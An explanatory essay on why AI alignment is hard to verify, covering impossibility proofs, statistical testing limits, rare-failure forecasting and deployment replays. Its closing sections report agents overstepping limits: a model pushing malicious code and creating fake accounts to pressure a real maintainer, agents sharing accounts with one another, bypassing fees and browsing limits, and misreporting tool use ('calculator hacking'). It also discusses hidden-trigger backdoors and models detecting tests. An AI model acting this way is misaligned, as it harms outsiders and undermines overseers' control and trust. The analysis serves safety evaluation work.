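The finite-query theorem applies to a verifier that must finish in polynomial time and so can try only a limited number of inputs. For any such set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same answers on all of them, but only one is aligned, because they behave differently on other inputs. The verifier has the same evidence about both, so it returns the same verdict. It therefore either approves the misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

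Agarwal's example is a classifier with a single parameter, its cut-off. The classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and flags it if it is at or above the cut-off. Suppose the number measures how risky a request is and the specification requires a cut-off of at most 0.05. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.04 meets the specification, and one with a cut-off of 0.06 does not. But a verifier that tests only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish them, because both classifiers flag all nine inputs.

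In general, n queries divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the cut-off lies in that interval, the answers don't show where. Even the best estimate, the middle of the interval, can be wrong by half its width. The worst-case error is therefore at least 1/(2(n + 1)), which shrinks with more queries, from 0.05 for nine to 0.0005 for 999, but never reaches zero.

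### Weaknesses in the proof

In this example the verifier could read the parameter, 0.04 or 0.06, and compare it with 0.05 without trying any input. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the finite-query theorem counts only the inputs the verifier tries. Reading one number takes almost no time, so tractability doesn't explain this restriction. The proof about the two-neuron toy network also covered infinitely many inputs without trying any of them.

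The verifier is also at a disadvantage because Agarwal places the cut-offs after the queries are fixed. A single query at 0.05 would separate the two classifiers. If the verifier can choose each query after seeing the previous answer, it can halve the interval with each query. Nine queries leave an interval 1/512 wide, and the estimate is wrong by at most about 0.001 instead of 0.05.

A language model could have a hidden trigger, behaving well unless a message contains one particular sequence of 20 tokens. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length, and binary search doesn't help, because a good answer to one message gives almost no information about which sequence is the trigger. The finite-query theorem is therefore an obstacle for customers and for auditors who can only send messages and read replies. The developer can also read the parameters, but a large model has billions of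 them, and working out what they do on every input runs into the hardness theorem.

Much of the conclusion depends on the assumption that the certificate must cover the full input space. In the March version, Agarwal also assumed that for any finite set of inputs, some pair of systems agrees on that set but differs in alignment, which is nearly the finite-query theorem itself. This assumption is fair for a verifier that knows nothing about the system or where people will use it. But Agarwal grants that if a developer can specify and bound the conditions of use, a sound and tractable certificate becomes possible, and the challenge is then to ensure that the bound accurately represents those conditions. The theorem does not show how anyone would do this for a chat assistant.

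Limiting the inputs does not necessarily make verification fast. The result of Katz and colleagues holds even for bounded ranges of inputs, although small ranges are usually easier to verify in practice.

The March version also contained a third barrier. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the network's internal activity but none of its outputs. Agarwal argued that two networks with identical outputs on every input can still differ in alignment, so a sound verifier can't classify both correctly. However, the same version assumed that alignment depends only on the system's output for each input, which means two such networks can't differ in alignment.

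One piece of evidence for this barrier came from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, and the agents learned to run to the end. On those levels they behaved like agents seeking the coin, but they still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. In May, Agarwal retitled the paper "No Certificate for Alignment" and claimed only two impossibilities.

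Finally, NP-hardness describes the hardest cases in a family of ever larger networks, and any particular network may be easy to verify. Solvers settled all 18 problems for an image network with 138 million parameters, although the general problem is NP-hard. Großmann similarly cautions that such results limit the prospects for a general procedure, but that some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

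### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita wants to rule out the exceptions that Agarwal left open, one of which is that every real computer is finite. Melo and colleagues (2025) had proposed limiting AI systems to programs that are certain to finish, because an exhaustive check is then possible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single finite system but objects that a universal certificate would have to cover every possible finite hardware configuration. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. This theorem applies because the configurations have no maximum size, even though each one is finite. A shop that runs its agent on one known computer system doesn't need a universal certificate.

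For a single finite system, the obstacle is size. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any monitor to go through one by one. However, Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers without searching most of its positions. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the structure of the problem, not just the number of positions.

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem concerns systems that rewrite their own programs. Let P be a safety property and Φ a rule that turns each program into its modified successor. If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some technical conditions hold, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves its status with respect to P. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under Φ" instead of to P itself, so it too depends on computations that can run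 forever.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can predict whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. A safety certificate could last only if the system's behaviour had stopped changing, in which case the system would no longer be general.

This does not follow, as an example from the same paper shows. Let P be the property that a program gives an answer for every input, and let Φ turn every program into one that answers at most the input 0. No modified program has P, so anyone who knows that a program has P now can correctly predict, without calculation, that it will lose P. The theorem still holds in this case, but only because it also covers programs whose present status nobody knows. For some other rules of modification, the prediction is impossible in general, so a weaker version of the claim is true.

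Gumbau Mezquita also uses the word "general" in an unusual way, tying it to unrestricted self-modification. By that definition, a language model whose developer doesn't change its parameters between releases is narrow, even if it can discuss any subject. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem need not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes. If a refund agent were free to rewrite everything except the checker in front of the payment system, its behaviour could keep changing for years while the limit on payments still held.

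A further theorem extends the finite-query argument to systems that change over time. Some system will behave well on whichever inputs a tester examines in each round and badly on all the others. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is infinite and that the tester can't look inside the system. A set of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs is finite but large enough to have nearly the same effect.

### A hardness result for finite inputs

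*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safety can be hard to verify even when the set of possible inputs is finite, because that set can be very large. One can build a system that acts safely when a logical formula with m yes/no variables is true, and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values. "A or not A" passes this test, while "A or B" fails on one combination in four. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. A single counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for showing that none exists. A fast, general safety verifier would provide such a method.

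Yao extends the result to systems that may occasionally fail. If the formula is false for even one combination, the system fails on at least a 2⁻ᵐ share of inputs, so verification remains hard for any permitted error rate below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao argues that for a sufficiently complex system, the error rates required for high-stakes uses, such as one in a billion, fall within this intractable range.

Yao's proof covers a demand for no failures at all, but for a system with 100 variables it does not cover a limit of one failure in a billion. That limit is far above the range the proof covers, which extends only to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The limit falls within the range only if the system has 29 variables or fewer, and a computer that tries 1,000 combinations a second can test all 537 million or so combinations of 29 variables in about six days. For larger systems, a random sample can show with high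 confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that somebody knows how to draw a fair sample.

Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that capable AI systems search for unusual situations and that a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input; the program that beat KataGo at Go, for example, found positions that ordinary play almost never produces. But the hardness proof is about the worst system a verifier might have to judge, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to verify. Both worries apply when someone has deliberately made a system hard to inspect. Yao describes one such case, in which a secret cryptographic key triggers the harmful behaviour and finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the encryption.

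### What changes with a finite context window

Real language models have a context window, a limit on how many tokens they can take into account at once. Agarwal's May version discusses this limit in a remark, and it matters a great deal for the undecidability results. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all formal questions about idealised transformers with both an encoder and a decoder are undecidable. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) asks whether any input leads another type of language model to a given result. This is undecidable in general but becomes decidable once the context has a maximum length.

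Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study an intermediate case. Their transformers calculate with limited precision, as real computers do, but take inputs of any length. An algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts any string at all, but under standard assumptions the worst cases take doubly exponential time. This is because a fairly small transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with its size, so the shortest string it accepts may be about that long. For N = 5, that is 4.3 billion tokens. A model with a window of a million tokens could never receive such a string, so this source of difficulty does not arise for it.

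A model with a fixed context window has a finite but enormous number of possible inputs. An agent that saves notes in files and rereads them later is less strictly limited by the window, because its behaviour can depend on far more text than fits in it. The agent's storage is still finite, but the number of possible states is even larger.

| Result | What does the work | What it means for one fixed model with a limited window |
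|---|---|---|
| Agarwal: undecidable for systems that can compute anything | Unbounded computation | Doesn't apply, since a complete check is possible in principle |
| Agarwal: NP-hard for ReLU networks | Size | The check may be slow, but a particular network can be easy |
| Agarwal: finitely many queries are not enough | Unbounded inputs, or size if the inputs are finite | Applies to testers who see only the answers |
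| Bergsträßer and colleagues: doubly exponential time | Unbounded length of the input | The very long strings behind the proof can't occur |
| Gumbau Mezquita: no certificate for all finite machines | No upper limit on the size of the machine | Doesn't apply to a known machine |
| Gumbau Mezquita: no general test of whether safety survives modification | Unbounded computation and freely chosen modifications | Doesn't apply while the model stays the same |
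| Yao: coNP-complete | Size | Applies to perfect safety, or to error limits below 2⁻ᵐ |

The results that depend on size are about the hardest models anyone could construct, and researchers don't know how closely trained language models resemble them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of what transformers can compute, describes relating this worst-case analysis to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. Training might produce regularities that a proof could exploit, as the rules of checkers did for Schaeffer and colleagues. But nobody has yet found enough such regularities to verify a large language model on all its inputs.

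## What test results say about untested situations

Developers who can't verify a model on every input test it on some inputs and draw conclusions about the rest. The shop, for example, can test its refund agent on a random sample of incoming messages.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent mishandles a share p of all messages, and the shop tests it on n messages that it draws independently. The chance that the agent gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants to know how large p could be before a clean record becomes an unlikely fluke, so it sets this chance to 5%:

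(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. This means that any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such sets of n tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
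|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | up to 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | up to 1 |

A single failure in 30,000 tests raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. If the shop then repairs the agent, it has to start counting again, because the repaired agent is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount.

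### Cars and flight computers

In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. The rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly that far without a human driver, but their software had changed along the way. For some other comparisons, the report's figure is hundreds of billions of miles.

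Requirements for aircraft are much stricter. A common one allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this still leaves a chance of about 1 in 10 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has such a failure within 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

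Repairing faults as testers find them doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a small program in which testers had found six bugs. They estimated that the program would meet the requirement after testers removed 23 bugs, but that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

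Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. Someone who starts with strong confidence needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. A good record with similar projects justifies little of that belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 chance that it will succeed again.

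These limits depend on how fast the tests run. Butler and Finelli point out that if a program receives one input a month in service, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 article looking back on their work, Littlewood and Strigini say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was still uncertain whether the simulator and the program that marks the results were correct.

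Running enough tests is easier for language models than for aircraft. A service with 100 million uses a day reaches 300 million in three days, and its developer can run many copies of the model at once. Making sure that the tests resemble the situations the model will encounter is much harder.

### Messages that the tests leave out

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests come from the deployment distribution, meaning that each kind of situation turns up in the tests as often as it will in use. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 30,000 messages from an archive that only people wrote. The agent fails on one such message in a million, so there is a 97% chance that the shop sees no failure and concludes that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But 1% of new messages come from customers' AI assistants, which argue more cleverly, and the agent fails on one in ten of those. The true failure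 rate is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, ten times the shop's limit. The messages missing from the archive make up 1% of the traffic and cause 99.9% of the failures. More tests on old messages would lower the calculated limit without changing the true rate. A fair sample of 30,000 new messages, however, would have included about 300 from AI assistants and revealed about 30 failures.

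Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is. Engineers can't test a refund agent the way they can test a bridge, with a heavier load than it will ever carry, because they can't define a "heavier" message.

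Even with a random sample, the shop therefore still needs to know something about the environment. It needs a reason to believe that its sample and its future messages come from the same source.

### Estimating the share of new situations

A sample also contains information about what is missing from it. Alan Turing found a way to use this information while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War, as *STADS* (2018) recounts. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

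Suppose the shop sorts 10,000 logged messages into kinds and finds that 400 are the only message of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is that 400/10,000, or 4%, of future messages will be of a kind not in the log. To see why, imagine picking one logged message at random and treating it as the last to arrive. Its kind would have been new to the shop only if none of the other 9,999 messages shared it, which is true for 400 of the 10,000. If the messages are independent draws from an unchanging source, the next message should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

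The estimate doesn't require listing the missing kinds or guessing how many there are. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error for n messages is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 messages, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

The Good-Turing estimate partly fills a gap in Karni and Vierø's treatment of unawareness, where the probability of "none of the above" was only a person's belief. If the agent fails on at most 0.01% of messages of known kinds, and an estimated 4% of messages are of new kinds, its overall failure rate is at most about 4.01%. The real rate may be far lower, since the agent may handle most new kinds well. If the shop had tested the agent on all 10,000 messages and found no failures, the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.03%. Good-Turing is useful when marking that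 many answers is impractical, because the shop can test the known kinds carefully and use the log to estimate what share of messages those tests don't cover.

The estimate is less useful for very rare kinds. A kind that makes up one in a million messages has a 99% chance of being absent from the log. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but new kinds may still appear later. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the unseen share accurately relative to its size for every possible distribution. A typical error of 0.8 percentage points matters little when the estimate is 4%, but it is far too large for showing that the share is below one in a million.

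### What counts as a new kind

The 4% estimate depends on how the shop sorts its messages. If it sorts them by the 20 return reasons on its form, each reason will probably appear hundreds of times, and the estimate will be 0%. If it counts only identically worded messages as the same kind, nearly every message will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. For a useful estimate, the shop needs a sorting between these two, in which messages are the same kind if the agent will handle them all correctly or all wrongly. This is close to the relevance condition, and the shop can't check it without understanding the agent. So the shop doesn't have to describe the set of possible messages, but it still has to describe which differences between messages matter.

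Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with wearable motion sensors. They divided recordings of two people into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity alone, such as walking or cycling, gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The share of windows in kinds with few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples.

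Pal and colleagues found the same 95% when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, which they take as evidence that the problem is general. This evidence is weak, because dividing any data set finely enough pushes the share towards 100%. The windows also overlap by half, so neighbouring windows usually belong to the same kind. Kinds with a single example are therefore scarcer than in an independent sample, which would make a Good-Turing estimate from such data too optimistic.

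### Traffic scenes and software tests

Developers of automated cars face the same question when they collect traffic scenes for testing. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) explains a method from Hauer and colleagues, who imagine one more category of scene with a chosen probability and calculate how many scenes a team must record to be confident of having met every category. If the category makes up 1 in 10,000 scenes, the team needs about 30,000 scenes to be 95% sure of having recorded it, by the same calculation as the rule of three. If there are 100 such categories, the team needs about 76,000 scenes to be equally sure of having recorded them all. The team has to choose the 1 in 10,000 figure itself, and the result does not cover rarer categories.

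Other teams label scenes with tags such as "cutting in" and measure how well the recordings cover the tags. This method can't reveal a kind of scene that has no tag. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that a set of more than 200,000 highway scenes in ten categories can reach 100% coverage under certain conditions. That score applies only to the aspects the researchers chose to measure, and they leave completeness to future work.

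Whether more driving solves the problem depends on how many kinds of rare surprise there are. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that developers may never finish if they just drive until something fails, fix it and repeat. Suppose a car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles. There could be 1,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, or a million kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. In either case, the car meets about 1,000 surprises in a million miles. If the developers fix each kind after its first appearance, by then they have fixed about 63% of the kinds in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

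Developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell these worlds apart. In the first, about 370 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so about 37% of future surprises would be of a new kind. In the second, nearly all 1,000 would be unique, so the developers would know that fixing them one at a time is hopeless. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that many surprises may be unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. This makes the second world more plausible for roads.

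Software testers use fuzzers, programs that automatically generate huge numbers of test inputs. *STADS* treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as a catch, so testers can borrow ecologists' methods for estimating how many species they have yet to find. If no test has exposed an error, any input that does must belong to a new species. The chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance of finding an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes. The limit applies only to inputs from the fuzzer, and an attacker can choose others.

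### Forecasts from the most dangerous test queries

A language model generates text partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad behaviour. This makes each test more informative, because queries that all got harmless answers can still differ in how likely they are to get a harmful one.

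Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 should have a probability of 10⁻², and the most dangerous of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. The developer can therefore forecast, without having seen a harmful answer, that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in ten.

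Jones and colleagues base this pattern on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They turn each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the share S(ψ) of queries with a score above ψ then follows a straight line at the top end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer queries.

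Most of the experiments used Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. The researchers used small sets of these queries to forecast the results for large ones. When they forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all sizes of test set, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

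Even when the forecasts are off by a factor of 50, they can still show a developer that a clean test is misleading. The danger may also be spread over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 39%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Attackers who learn from the model's answers would change the distribution of queries, as would customers who find new uses for the model. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, which may be unusual by chance. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries.

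A forecast can fail even if the test sample is fair. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a message contains a certain password, and one message in 50,000 does. A test set of 1,000 messages has a 2% chance of including one with the password. If it doesn't, the test results show no sign of the problem, because similar messages without the password don't cause even slightly bad behaviour. Extrapolating from test results to rare failures works only when those failures are more extreme versions of common near misses. Agarwal's finite-query theorem relies on the same kind of gap between tested and untested inputs.

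### Measuring rarer failures with fewer tests

Several teams in 2026 found ways to measure a small probability directly instead of extrapolating to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular query. The method changes the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version and collects answers from that version. To correct for the change, it weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the original does so once in 10,000. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/1,000, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model,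 there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim et al., 2026) applies the same principle to test questions. Its method learns which questions a model tends to get wrong, samples those more often, and then corrects for the oversampling. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in steps. They find the tenth of prompts that lead to the longest answers, search among similar prompts for the tenth that lead to even longer ones, and continue until they reach the target length. If 20 of 100 prompts exceed that length after three such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. They used this method to measure how often twelve models,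 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give very long answers, with as few as 200 tests.

To calculate such a probability, Eshra and colleagues need a distribution of prompts that they can specify exactly. They use a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the probabilities change if they use a different second model. They therefore present their results as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. The prompts in this distribution don't resemble the ones customers write.

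### Replaying real conversations

A developer with many users can draw better tests from their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a user's conversation with the current model, removes details that identify the user, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replayed conversations also resemble real use, which reduces the risk that the new model detects the test and behaves differently.

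The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But the team's forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were better than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of content, and were no better on average score.

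The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2. To find the cause, they used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained even though the model and conversations now matched those in the live service, so the errors came from how the replay imitated that service. With a perfect imitation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

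Even a representative sample of messages may therefore not represent the situations a model will face. In this test, more of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live service than from differences between old and new conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software for generating the answers, which differed from the live version. They have since corrected it. Tool use is harder to reproduce, especially for agents that edit files or send requests over a network, because their next input depends on the state of other computers. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. After this model gained access to the original session, a copy of the code and past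 tool replies, among other things, a third model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging, but differences that the third model misses could still affect how an agent behaves.

#### Problems that a replay can miss

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for them to find it. They assumed that their search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of 700,000 answers, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they can be 95% confident of finding every kind that occurs in more than 0.00286% of answers. In a service that gives 100 million answers a day, a problem just below that rate would occur about 2,900 times a day. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for the same sample, but only if someone would recognise a failure the first time it appeared.

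The sample is too small to reliably include much rarer failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. But with 100 million conversations a day, users would encounter it about ten times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as Angell and colleagues do with answers.

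The sample also excludes conversations with attached files and those from business customers or people who refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Outsiders have even less data to draw on. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who agreed to publish their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently.

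Even the private data go out of date. The rates of many kinds of misbehaviour changed more from week to week under a single model than when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this, but changes in what people asked could also have contributed. New abilities cause a larger gap between old conversations and new ones. If a new model can manage a user's bank account and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no requests to do so, so replaying more of them would not help.

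## Tests of agents that act on live systems

To test abilities that earlier models lacked, a developer has to give an agent new tasks and let it act. An agent that runs commands, opens websites and sends messages needs something to act on. If testers connect it to real websites and real people, the test takes place in the same open environment as later use, and nobody can list everything the agent might find or change there. In 2026, several tests affected people who had no part in them.

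### A hacking test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

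In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's testers could describe the simulated network because they had set it up, but the agents' operating environment also included the internet, which the agents could reach without breaking out of anything. The behaviour specification also lacked an instruction to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way with the correct instructions.

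The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. The usual statistical methods for testing, including the rule of three, rely on runs being independent and conditions staying the same. Here, an early run changed the environment of later ones, so the usual margin of error does not apply to the observed failure rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs).

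### Replays with a target described as real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explains the attack. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their work with a summary to fit it into their context window. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 facts, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, using a simulator without internet access to produce the replies of the websites and tools. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

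With about four added facts, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Whether such an attack is acceptable depends on whether the maintainer is real, and test environments deliberately make invented maintainers look real. Malicious code could harm many people if the maintainer is real but harms nobody if the maintainer is invented, and the agent may see the same web page in both cases. The description therefore fails on relevance unless the agent can work out which case it is in. Mythos 5 often judged this badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions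 for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists motivated reasoning as a cause, along with failures in operational security and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

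The replays were simulations, so Mythos 5 may not have believed the added facts. But when asked directly, it repeatedly acknowledged that a real person would suffer, which counts against this explanation. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test.

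### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Less dramatic actions can be even harder to anticipate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from the company's tests and everyday work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool. US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency and considered the real-world impact minimal.

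A tester listing dangerous things on the internet could easily leave out web forms. The harm a form can do depends on how people act after receiving a submission, which a copy of the website would not show. If a refund agent used a form to complain about a courier, for instance, the copy could show the submitted text but not whether anyone lost a day's work because of it.

Some tests have had access to live systems without the testers' knowledge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told, in an outside partner's tests, that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts,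 one of which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The description of the environment in these tests was wrong to include "there is no internet access", just as it would be wrong to assume that an aircraft's wheels always turn while it moves along the runway. A tester who relies on a closed environment therefore needs evidence that it is closed.

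### Closed tests and open tests

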